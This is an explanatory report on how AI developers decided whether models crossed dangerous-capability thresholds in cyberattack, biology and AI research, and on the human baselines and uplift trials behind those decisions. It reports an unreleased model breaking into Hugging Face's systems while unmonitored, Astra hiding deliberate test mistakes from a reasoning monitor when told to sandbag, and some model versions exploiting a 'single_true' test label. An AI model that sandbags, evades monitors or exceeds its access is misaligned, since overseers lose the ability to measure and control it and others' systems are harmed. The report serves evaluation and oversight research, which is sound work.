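On 22 May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards, the third level on the scale it used at the time. They included stronger security and filters aimed at chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic said it could no longer clearly rule out that its model had crossed the threshold for helping people with basic training make such weapons, though it did not say that Opus 4 had crossed it. It had ruled this out for every earlier model. Anthropic called the decision precautionary and provisional, and it ruled out the next level up.

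OpenAI made a similar decision that July about ChatGPT agent, a system that browses the web and operates a computer for its user. OpenAI treated the agent as High in biology and chemistry, but said it had no definitive evidence that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI had announced in June that its models were approaching this threshold.

Google DeepMind made a weaker claim in June 2025, when it reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had set off its early warning for cyberattack. In August it reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had set off the early warning for weapons. An early warning means that a later model might reach the threshold within months, so the company tests more often and starts its work on safeguards sooner.

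None of these announcements reported a finding that a model had crossed a threshold. They are also hard to prove wrong. Even if a later Anthropic study had shown that Opus 4 gave novices little help, the company's May 2025 statement that it couldn't rule out the danger would still have been true at the time. No developer is known to have completed such a study and then removed a model's safeguards.

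### Astra and the Critical level for cyberattack

OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026. By August it had to consider the Critical level for Astra, a model still in development. OpenAI's wording became firmer in less than four weeks.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it "cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities", a conclusion it had reached the night before. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* described "preliminary evidence" that Astra might meet the threshold. On 1 September, OpenAI wrote, "We now believe Astra meets the Critical cybersecurity capability threshold". This is the clearest case of a developer revising a precautionary decision, and OpenAI revised it by becoming more confident that the threshold had been met.

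As evidence, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning 41 known software flaws into working attacks. But its training data may have included some of the answers. On one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw, then recalled and used a different published flaw in the same software. OpenAI therefore built a new version of the test from flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended, much as the Berkeley researchers had collected new photographs for ImageNet. On the new version, Astra far outperformed OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws.

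The most relevant evidence came from attacks on real, widely used software. OpenAI's experts gave Astra a goal, the source code and standard tools, but were not allowed to suggest ideas. Astra broke into a browser after 29 hours, but the experts then realised that this copy lacked some of the protections in the public release. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt its attack to that release. It also took full control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours, starting from an ordinary user's account.

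These results show that Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws without help. It is less clear whether it could do so in "many hardened real-world critical systems", as the threshold requires. OpenAI describes it doing so in one browser and one operating system. Irregular, a security company that tested Astra before release, saw it solve 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's successes included attacks on browsers, phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

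A model can also cross the threshold by meeting only the second condition, which is to plan and carry out a novel attack on a hardened target from a general instruction. Given later evidence on this condition, OpenAI's decision was probably right, even though the evidence it published for the first condition covers few targets. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports how models performed in a simulated attack on a hardened corporate network run by AISI, the British government's AI testing body. Astra completed 11 tests before an unrelated technical fault stopped the twelfth. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, completed all 12, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed every one.

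### What the Astra decision triggered

OpenAI acted before it had a firm finding. On 7 August it paused any internal work with Astra that didn't meet new security requirements, and began monitoring all of Astra's work as an agent, including during training and testing. It later encrypted stored copies of the model, delayed the release, and limited access to the most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers.

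OpenAI also acted because, during a test that summer, one of its unreleased models (not Astra) had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had not been monitoring the model because it had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). OpenAI then required monitoring for its most capable training runs, which adds about 20% to their computing costs.

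OpenAI paused some training for two weeks after the break-in and held back certain larger runs for longer. It continued smaller-scale work in the meantime and restarted a large run on 28 August.

If OpenAI had made a finding of Critical on 7 August instead of a precautionary decision, it would have had to halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. It said only that it couldn't rule out the Critical level, which left it more freedom to choose which work to pause. On 1 September it announced both the finding and that the safeguards were good enough for release. OpenAI could reply that it had specified the new controls within days and paused whatever did not meet them, which is close to what the rule requires. But an outsider can't tell exactly when the company thought its controls were good enough for a Critical model.

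### Other ratings in the same system card

In the summary of its biology assessment in the Astra system card, OpenAI says it determined that Astra "reaches" the High level. But in the detailed discussion, it concludes that the model should be "precautionarily treated as High" and adds that laboratory studies might change this. A reader who saw only the summary would not know that the classification was a precaution. More than a year after ChatGPT agent, OpenAI still had not settled whether its models crossed this threshold.

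Astra passed the warning scores on three of the four tests for the High level. OpenAI based these scores on the performance of human experts. One of the three results depends on how OpenAI counts refusals. Astra got 63% of the 60 questions right on a test of practical laboratory knowledge, below the warning score of 80%. But it had been trained to refuse dangerous questions, so OpenAI also calculated a score that counts every refusal as a correct answer, a deliberately cautious assumption. That score was 90%. Astra refused 16 questions, and it would have had to know the answers to at least 10 of them to reach 80%.

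OpenAI is also considering retiring this test and another of the three, because models may now score too close to the maximum for the results to be informative. Without those two tests, Astra would be above one warning score and below the other.

OpenAI used four prediction tests, three of them new, for the Critical level in biology. The table shows the better score where OpenAI tested both the normal model and a version without trained refusals.

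| What the model had to predict | Warning score | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| How well variants of a virus shell package | 0.600 | 0.528 | 0.529 |
| How mutations change a human protein | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Which bat coronaviruses enter which cells | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| How a virus of bacteria will evolve (lower is better) | 9.40 | 12.58 | – |

Astra did not reach any of the four warning scores, and it missed most by a wide margin. But OpenAI says the warning scores for the three new tests were difficult to set. It chose them after internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts, and it expects to change them.

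Replacing tests just as models improve could look like changing the criteria to suit the result, so OpenAI also reported Astra's results on the two tests it was retiring. Astra scored far below the warning score on both, so the change didn't affect its rating. One of the old tests also had a flaw. The model was not supposed to know that each question had exactly one right answer, but some versions of Astra worked this out from a label in the testing software that included "single_true".

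In September, OpenAI rated Astra below High in AI research. One test used 41 problems from OpenAI's own experiments, most of them bugs that had taken researchers hours or days to fix. Astra solved 78%, still below the warning score. Less than 11 weeks later, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and rated it High, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). The new rating applied to a new model, so it did not correct the earlier one, but it shows how quickly a rating can become a poor guide to what a company's models can do.

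### Anthropic's decision on automated AI research

Anthropic checked whether new models were better than the existing trend predicted, because tests of a single model can't show whether AI progress is speeding up. *Over eight months of progress in two*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, quotes Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic fitted a line to the scores of eight earlier models on an index of general ability, and the line rose by about 13.6 points a year. Opus 4.7 scored 1.0 point above the line, which is less than a month of progress at that rate and within the margin of error.

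This method can miss an acceleration. The eight points leave room for a moderate change of pace, and a company's released model may not be its best. A participant in the discussion suggested that Anthropic might have trained Opus 4.7 on the outputs of a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview. If so, a score on the trend line would be weak evidence that progress had not sped up.

Anthropic also tests how well its models can stand in for its researchers. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the AI newsletter writer Mowshowitz, gives the scores from the company's August 2026 report: 54.8% for Mythos Preview, 50.3% for Mythos 5 and 62.8% for an unreleased model called Model 2. The company's report covered events only up to 15 July, which Mowshowitz thought was now a long delay.

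Mowshowitz had also criticised Anthropic's process earlier in the year. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, he agreed with the decision to release that model under ASL-3 safeguards, but argued that the process behind it was breaking down and was not on track to reliably give the right answer for Opus 5. A developer's good record is only limited reassurance, because a method that leads to the correct decision for one model can fail on a stronger one.

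Anthropic's November 2026 declaration that it had met this threshold, which Zinner quotes, was firmer than "cannot rule out", but it was a forecast about future models rather than a finding about an existing one. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* had earlier estimated that Claude models led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. That share rose quickly, but it doesn't measure how much faster the whole company makes progress.

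### Rules that changed as models approached them

Anthropic changed its ASL-3 safeguards on 14 May 2025, eight days before it first applied them. Under version 2.2 of its policy, the security standard no longer had to stop insiders from stealing a model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) if they already had access to the systems that process those weights. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt objected that Anthropic had quietly weakened the requirement. The threshold stayed the same, but the company had less to do once a model might have crossed it. Anthropic's later decision to stop committing unilaterally to some safeguards had a similar effect.

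In April 2025, OpenAI removed a model's ability to copy itself from its list of thresholds. It had previously tracked this ability as part of "model autonomy", which also included resisting shutdown. OpenAI kept thresholds for AI research but moved self-copying to a list of subjects for further study, saying it did not yet understand well enough how the ability would lead to severe harm.

OpenAI announced another rewrite of its framework on 18 August 2026, while it was still deciding about Astra. It said that most of the framework dated from December 2023 and no longer fitted the systems it was building. OpenAI did not use the rewrite to avoid a Critical rating, although the timing invites suspicion. Two weeks later it judged Astra against a Critical threshold worded essentially as it had been in April 2025, and found that the model met it.

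Some newer rules don't depend on a capability threshold. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. Reinforcement learning is the later stage of training, in which a model learns by trying tasks and receiving scores. Ideally these documents would be safety cases like those used in aviation, which are full arguments from evidence that the risk is acceptable, but OpenAI calls that an aspiration. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes safeguards for each stage of a model's life. The company keeps models in isolated environments during research, tests their alignment and monitors them closely when its staff use them, and adds protections against misuse at release.

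Pachocki has also proposed limits based on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before reinforcement learning begins. It is closely related to perplexity, the measure that Koenecke and colleagues applied to speech. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) explains that developers would agree on common limits and not cross one until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Such a limit leaves less room for argument than a phrase such as "meaningful help". Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published his company's own figures in response but warned that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. For example, it doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, so two models with the same loss could differ greatly in their ability to write software attacks.

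### What outsiders can check

Anyone can compare a published score with its warning score, or the wording of a decision with the wording of the threshold. Such a comparison shows that OpenAI described Astra's biology rating in two ways. Checking whether the scores are right requires access to the model, which outside testers often get late. According to its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, received access on 26 October and delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before OpenAI released the model.

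SecureBio found no distinct jump in biological ability, but an early version, with some outer filters switched off, rarely refused requests for help evading the screening of DNA orders. In response, OpenAI supplied a version that refused every such request.

Developers have to keep some evidence secret for a time. OpenAI withheld the names of the browser and operating system that Astra broke into because their makers might not have fixed the flaws. Outsiders therefore can't yet judge how well protected those systems were, which matters for whether Astra met the first condition of the Critical threshold.

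Secrecy affects assessments of automated AI research most. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, noted in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal tests and monitoring for signs of acceleration. METR received answers to more than two dozen questions.

METR had more access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It could publish its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the removed information could help other developers move faster. That reason is plausible, but without the evidence readers have to trust METR's judgement, and METR wrote that much of the removed evidence could support several interpretations.

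More access would not solve every problem, because a model might deliberately do badly on a test. When OpenAI told Astra to do this on a set of questions about dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor reading its written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate mistakes. The same monitor caught nearly all of those made by GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was following instructions, so this is not evidence that it underperformed in its real assessments. But OpenAI concluded that if the model tried to hide its abilities, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably". Counting refusals as correct answers doesn't help, since a model that hides its abilities can give a wrong answer instead of refusing.

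Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations access comparable to that of its own risk assessors. They could then check a decision against the evidence the company used. The public would still depend on what Anthropic allowed the evaluators to publish.

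## Human comparisons in tests of dangerous capabilities

OpenAI set several of Astra's biology warning scores by measuring human experts, so the model's rating depended partly on who those experts were and on their pay, tools and time. These details matter as much here as they did in the perception tests. Researchers have also begun to measure what people can do with a model's help, and in biology those results look very different from the exam scores.

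### A virology test that experts usually fail

The Virology Capabilities Test, which Götting and colleagues introduced in 2025, covers laboratory methods and the diagnosis of failed experiments. Virologists wrote and reviewed the questions, which exclude explicitly hazardous material. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on a new AI model, counts 279 questions in the test, 172 of them with images.

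Each question lists 4 to 10 statements, and an answer is right only if it picks out all the true ones and none of the false ones. If someone judges each statement correctly with probability q, independently of the others, then on a question with k statements

chance of a right answer = qᵏ

Someone who guesses (q = 0.5) gets 6% of four-statement questions right and 0.1% of ten-statement questions. Someone who judges 78% of statements correctly gets only about 22% of six-statement questions right.

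*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports an average score of 22.2% for expert virologists. They had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use any resource except AI models and colleagues. Their low score is partly due to strict marking, since an expert could know most of the relevant facts and still fail three questions in four.

Götting and colleagues gave each virologist questions from that person's own specialties. Otherwise, a model with broad knowledge could have outscored the virologists just because nobody works on every kind of virus. Even so, OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% and, as Zhang and colleagues note, the leading model outperformed 94% of the virologists. The virologists were not allowed to ask colleagues, which favoured the models because a virologist with a puzzling result would normally ask somebody.

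Developers still use the test. The *Beam Model Technical Report* places Beam among the highest-scoring models on the 107 questions without images, on which experts scored 21.1%. It also warns that these results don't carry over to the full test. With 107 questions, a score near 50% has a standard error of about 5 points, which is small enough to distinguish it from the experts' average but too large to rank several strong models.

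### Novices with and without a model

A model's exam score doesn't show whether people who lack the knowledge could get it from the model. Zhang and colleagues tested this with 57 people who had little or no experience of complex biology experiments. Ten of them, from fields such as English and philosophy, answered written questions over two months, alternating between the internet alone and the internet plus several models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and usually did one programming task each, with or without models.

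Across all the tasks, models raised the novices' accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%. Zhang and colleagues describe the novices with models as 4.16 times more accurate, with a 95% interval of 2.63 to 6.87, but this figure is an odds ratio:

odds ratio = (p₁ ÷ (1 − p₁)) ÷ (p₀ ÷ (1 − p₀))

Here p₁ is the share of right answers with models and p₀ the share without. Accuracy itself rose about 3.4-fold.

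On the virology test, novices with models scored 27.7%, higher than the experts. They also outscored experts on two of the other three tests that had an expert baseline. But the experts worked without models, so these results don't show that novices would match experts who had the same tools. The virology result also comes from the group of ten. Most of the people who answered written questions were hourly staff who got no bonus for right answers, so they had little reason to cheat but may not have tried hard either.

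The resources given to the comparison group made a large difference. For one virology design task, Zhang and colleagues gave all participants the published paper describing the main method. Novices without models scored 58.2% and novices with models scored 53.4%, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers suspect that the paper removed the need to search the literature, where a model might have helped most. The result is harder to interpret because some models refused requests and the participants' instructions accidentally left something out.

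All of these tasks took place on a computer. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial in a physical laboratory. The few earlier public trials of hands-on laboratory work were very small, short, or both.

Hong and colleagues recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates with little laboratory experience, half of them from biological sciences. This group is fairly close to the people Anthropic's weapons threshold is about, those with basic training. The researchers randomly assigned 76 participants to use only the internet and 77 to also use models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with their safety filters switched off. Everyone had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They received safety training and four hours of instruction in using models, but no laboratory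 protocols or help from staff.

The main outcome was whether a participant succeeded at all three central tasks, which included growing cells and molecular cloning. The assessors did not know which group each participant was in. The table shows the laboratory results alongside those from two of the written tests.

| Test | Without models | With models | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% | 5.4 |
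| A similar test on human pathogens | 10.4% | 41.3% | 4.0 |
| Laboratory: growing cells | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.25 |
| Laboratory: all three central tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 |

The last row compares five successes with four, and the 95% interval for the ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62. By a standard approximation, models would have to raise the completion rate from 6.6% to about 20% for a trial of this size to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. The main result therefore rules out little besides very large uplift.

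Hong and colleagues combined all five of the trial's tasks to get a more sensitive estimate, though they chose this analysis after the fact. They estimated that models multiply success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62 (the range that contains the true value with 95% probability if the statistical model is right). The whole range is below the 3.4-fold gain on the computer-based tasks.

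The gap probably isn't due to different models, because both trials used leading models from around mid-2025. Part of it arises because a success rate of 55% can't double. The odds ratio for growing cells doesn't have that limit, but at about 1.8 it is still well below 4.16. Much of what the laboratory novices lacked was probably manual skill and experience with equipment, which are hard to get from written answers. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. The models also made mistakes, and often gave wrong answers on the cloning task.

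The models did help people get started. The group with models was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked, and succeeded in growing cells about six days sooner. In a longer trial, that group might have completed more tasks than the other. The trial also tested models that are now more than a year old, so its results are weak evidence about how much a model like Astra would help.

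### How long a task takes people

METR measures the difficulty of software and AI research tasks by how long people need to complete them. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the main measure, the 50% time horizon, which is the human working time for tasks at which a model succeeds about half the time. Each model typically attempts each task eight times, according to METR (2026).

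The usual analysis assumes that difficulty for a model rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. If a person needs time t and the model's horizon is h,

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

where β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. With a horizon of one hour and β = 1, a model would complete 80% of 15-minute tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks.

The people were skilled professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, but they did not know the project in advance. Somebody who worked on it every day would often finish sooner. If these professionals had all taken half as long, every model's horizon would be half as long, with no change in what the models could do.

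*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) estimated how much such choices matter. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower horizons by a factor of 2.3. METR also averages only the times of successful attempts, although a person who gives up after six hours has shown that the task can take longer. Accounting for failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%.

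The measured speed of progress is much less sensitive to the human baseline, because an error that doubles every model's time horizon doesn't change the ratios between models. ErnestScribbler found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. METR's measure is therefore better for estimating how fast models improve than for determining whether a model has reached a particular level, which is what capability thresholds usually require. However, METR may have given the harder tasks to more skilled people, which could bias the trend as well.

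The human times are least reliable for the longest tasks, which matter most. In January, METR (2026) enlarged its collection from 170 to 228 tasks, including 31 that would take a person at least eight hours. It had measured human times for only five of these and estimated the rest. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, reports a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra doesn't take the 12 hours literally.

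Even if the human times were accurate, equal proportional increases in the time horizon would not be equally hard to achieve. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks taking people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for models than tasks taking people 2 minutes. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

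A model with a 12-hour time horizon succeeds half the time on tasks that take people 12 hours. This doesn't mean it is as reliable as people on those tasks, because METR's human times don't measure how often people succeed. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* argues for comparing models with people's actual success rates. METR has given those rates little weight because the participants had poor incentives to finish long tasks. The rates would then understate what motivated people can do and make human parity look closer than it is.

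METR's newest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), includes much longer tasks and some that require judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models also scored below people at grading philosophical arguments.

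Real office work may expose a similar weakness. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI. None of them, including the two that lead Epoch's index of general ability, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

METR has also tried to measure uplift for researchers directly. Its pilot, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), randomly assigned people to use either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours to make a training program run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. Nobody worked without a model, so the result measures only the gain from one model to the other. The total uplift from AI could be much larger.

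### Choosing experiments

Research also involves deciding which experiments to run and what to conclude from them. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this ability with eight AI research problems, such as choosing the data on which to train a language model. The person or model under test, called the Researcher, described an experiment in words. A separate AI agent, the Coder, wrote the program, ran it and reported the results. Every Researcher had the same Coder, Claude Opus 4.8, so differences in programming skill should not affect the comparison.

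The 24 human experts had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. They earned an average of $119 an hour, and Jaffe and Sherburn also paid them for 4 to 16 hours of reading before they started. They could not use AI to plan experiments or interpret the results. At least two experts attempted each problem, and the best attempt became the human baseline.

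Each attempt had up to 40 hours of computing on one powerful chip and 120 hours overall. Jaffe and Sherburn measured how efficiently the Researcher used the computing:

compute multiplier = experts' computing time to reach a score ÷ model's computing time to reach the same score

Claude Opus 5.5 had a compute multiplier of 2.30, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37, but its results averaged 1.14 on a scale where 0 is a deliberately weak solution and 1 is the best expert's final result. The choice of measure affects the trend even more. The compute multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, while their final scores have doubled about every 14.6 months since 2023.

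Comparing a model's average with the best of several people favours the people, as it did in IBM's transcription study. Opus 5.5 was still ahead, and an attempt cost about $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert's. But the interval accounts only for chance in the choice of problems and in the models' attempts, not for the possibility that other experts would have done better. With so few people per problem, that uncertainty could be considerable. Opus 5.5 also refused one of the eight problems, but its multiplier on the other seven was nearly the same, 2.25.

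The fixed Coder leaves several abilities untested. The Researcher never writes or debugs a program, and can't look at the Coder's work to find out why an experiment went wrong. A model could do well on TasteVal and still be a poor programmer. Another could lose an advantage it would have had from writing the code itself.

Jaffe and Sherburn checked the second possibility by having Opus 4.8 do both jobs. Its multiplier was 0.80, compared with 0.84 when it directed the Coder, so dividing the work made no detectable difference. The interval for the ratio runs from 0.69 to 1.67, so a moderate effect is still possible.

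Nobody ran the same check on the human experts, who may be used to working out an idea while programming it. An automatic monitor rejected 5.6 of their experiment descriptions per attempt, mostly for missing details, compared with 0.5 for Opus 5.5. The experts also asked far more questions about the Coder's progress. Rejected descriptions used no computing time, and rejections became much rarer as the experts gained practice, so the harm to their scores may have been small. The Coder and Opus 5.5 are both Claude models, so the Coder may follow Opus 5.5's descriptions more easily than a person's.

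TasteVal also doesn't test the choice of which problem to work on, and it gives the Researcher a quick, reliable score after each experiment. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four problems, Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier dropped from 1.12 to 0.54. The experts had worked with the scores visible, so 0.54 probably understates how well the model would compare with people under equal conditions. With only four problems, the drop could also be due to chance.

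Jaffe and Sherburn also looked for original ideas, but found no submission, from a model or an expert, with a major component that was new to the research literature. The strongest experts measured how much results varied by chance and ignored improvements smaller than that, which the models often did not do.

### The same model with a different setup

Human baselines and model scores both depend on effort. Jaffe and Sherburn tested Opus 5.0 under several different reasoning limits.

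| Setting for Claude Opus 5.0 | Compute multiplier | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Low effort | 0.58 | 0.39–0.93 |
| Medium effort | 0.97 | 0.58–1.81 |
| Maximum effort | 1.29 | 0.69–2.33 |
| Maximum effort, with extra thinking between experiments | 2.11 | 1.47–2.96 |

The model was clearly less efficient than the best experts at low effort and clearly more efficient in the last row. The last step was smaller than it looks in the table. On a common set of six problems, extra thinking multiplied efficiency by 1.38, but the interval includes no gain.

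A developer that wants to rule out a dangerous ability needs the score from the most effective setup, but it can be hard to predict which setup that is. When METR moved its tests to different software, OpenAI o3's time horizon on the old tasks fell from 94 to 78 minutes, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164. METR found that the old software had given o3 a small but statistically significant advantage. On the enlarged set of tasks, o3's time horizon was almost the same with the old and new software.

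People can also do worse with a model than the model does alone. In Zhang and colleagues' trial, the best model alone scored 49.2% on a molecular biology test, while novices with access to models scored 25.3%. Most participants tried to verify the models' answers, and they may have rejected some correct ones. A trial with inexperienced users can therefore underestimate the uplift that experienced users would get.

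### What developers report about the people

Readers can judge a human baseline only if its authors describe it. In 2025, Wei and colleagues wrote a checklist for human baselines and applied it to 115 of them. They concluded that the usual methods were not rigorous or well documented enough to measure differences between people and models reliably.

*STREAM (ChemBio)*, the reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, requires developers to justify comparing a model's average score with anything other than the human average, such as the best expert's score. A developer that uses no human baseline has to explain why one would be unsuitable or impractical and offer another point of reference, such as the scores of earlier models.

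*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three developers' reports from spring 2025 with this standard. All three developers included several of the recommended details, but many details appeared inconsistently and a few appeared in none of the reports. The developers wrote their reports before the standard came out that August, so the comparison doesn't show whether they would follow it.

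## Which lessons carry over from perception to danger

Better descriptions of the people in a human baseline would help in any comparison between people and machines. The other lessons from tests with photographs, telephone calls and faces need some changes when the question is whether a model is dangerous. Those lessons are to test models on new data, expect scores to overstate the machine's ability, consider the consequences of each kind of mistake, and report results separately for different groups.

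### One success or ten in a row

A model that fails on new data doesn't have general human parity, as ImageNet models showed when tested on new photographs. But a model that fails most of the time can still be dangerous, just as a burglar who can pick only one lock in 20 will probably get into at least one house on a street of 50.

NIST's formula for the risk of a false match also applies to an attacker's repeated attempts. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 5% and n = 50, that is about 92%. The attacker also has to recognise the success, because fifty suggestions with one right answer among them are of little use to somebody who can't tell which one is right.

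Other harms require every step in a series to succeed. The chances multiply, as they do for the statements in a virology question, so ten steps with a 90% chance each all succeed only about 35% of the time. A 5% success rate on a harm that needs only one success can therefore be more dangerous than a 90% success rate on each step of a long series.

Real models also rank differently on the two measures. *Bank-World* (2026) gave AI agents eight attempts at each of 25 banking tasks. In one setting, a Gemini model completed 19 tasks at least once but none all eight times. A Claude Opus model completed 17 at least once and six all eight times. A bank would rather use Opus, but someone who needs only one success would do slightly better with Gemini.

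The 92% figure depends heavily on the attempts being independent. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) shows that the formula gives only an upper limit when attempts tend to succeed or fail together, and that no number of retries helps with a task the model can never do. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026) adds that using an average success rate for tasks of unequal difficulty makes retries look more effective than they are. Each of the invented cases below has an average success rate of 5%.

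| Where the 5% comes from | 50 attempts on one random target | One attempt on each of 50 random targets |
|---|---|---|
| Every target gives way on 5% of attempts | 92% | 92% |
| Half give way on 10% of attempts, half never | 50% | 92% |
| One in 20 always gives way, the rest never | 5% | 92% |

Persistence may not help an attacker who wants one particular bank, but it helps a great deal if any bank will do. The figures in the last column are too high if the banks all run the same software, because attacks would then tend to succeed or fail at all of them together.

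Switching models can also help more than retrying. *CWE-bench* (2026) gave agents four attempts to repair each of 250 software flaws. GPT-6 Astra repaired 55% of them every time and 73% at least once, so retries added fairly little. Claude Opus 5.5 repaired 79% at least once, and together with two other leading models it repaired 90%. These were defensive tasks, but an attacker can switch models too, and a developer's test of its own model won't measure the benefit of switching.

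Cyberattack is the hazard that most resembles the burglar's case, because a program can usually check whether it got in, and a failed attempt costs little. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models broke into a simulated corporate network whose builders had not planted a route for them to find. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), the newer model's quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing, so fifty runs at that price would cost about $2,500.

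However, AISI had switched off the model's safeguards, a setup error gave it a head start, and no security team was watching. Defenders who can shut an attacker out limit how much repeated attempts help. Suppose each attempt has a 5% chance of success and each failure has a 10% chance of getting the attacker permanently shut out. Even with unlimited attempts, the attacker's chance of ever succeeding is then 0.05 ÷ (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.1), or about 34%.

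Biological and chemical weapons are closer to the ten steps, since somebody has to obtain materials, make the weapon and deliver it. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) cite a database of past plots in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, a study by Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights. Of 89 biological plots in which people apparently meant to release an agent, 23 led to use and none caused 100 or more casualties. Of 387 chemical plots, 214 led to use and 11 caused that many casualties. The novices in the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues could attempt each task as often as they liked, but few completed all three central tasks.

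A model could still improve these chances by helping people recover from failures. If someone notices each failed step and can repeat it once, a step's chance of success rises from 90% to 99%, and the chance of completing all ten rises from 35% to 90%. Raising each step's chance from 90% to 95% without retries would raise the overall chance to only 60%. Help with diagnosing failed experiments, which the Virology Capabilities Test measures, may therefore matter more than slightly better instructions.

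Automated AI research has features of both cases. A team can run hundreds of experiments and keep the best if a score shows which ones worked. A long project without such feedback depends on a series of sound judgements.

New data still matters for all these hazards because a developer needs to know whether the success rate on realistic targets is low or zero, and a small test isn't enough to establish which. Twenty failures in a row are compatible with a true success rate as high as 14%, and at that rate 50 independent attempts would almost certainly include at least one success.

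### Which way the scores err

The perception announcements mostly erred in the machines' favour, by choosing a weak human baseline or claiming more than the test had covered. These errors don't justify discounting alarming capability results. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) explains that success in a test sets a lower bound on what a model can do, but failure doesn't set an upper bound, since a better attempt might have succeeded.

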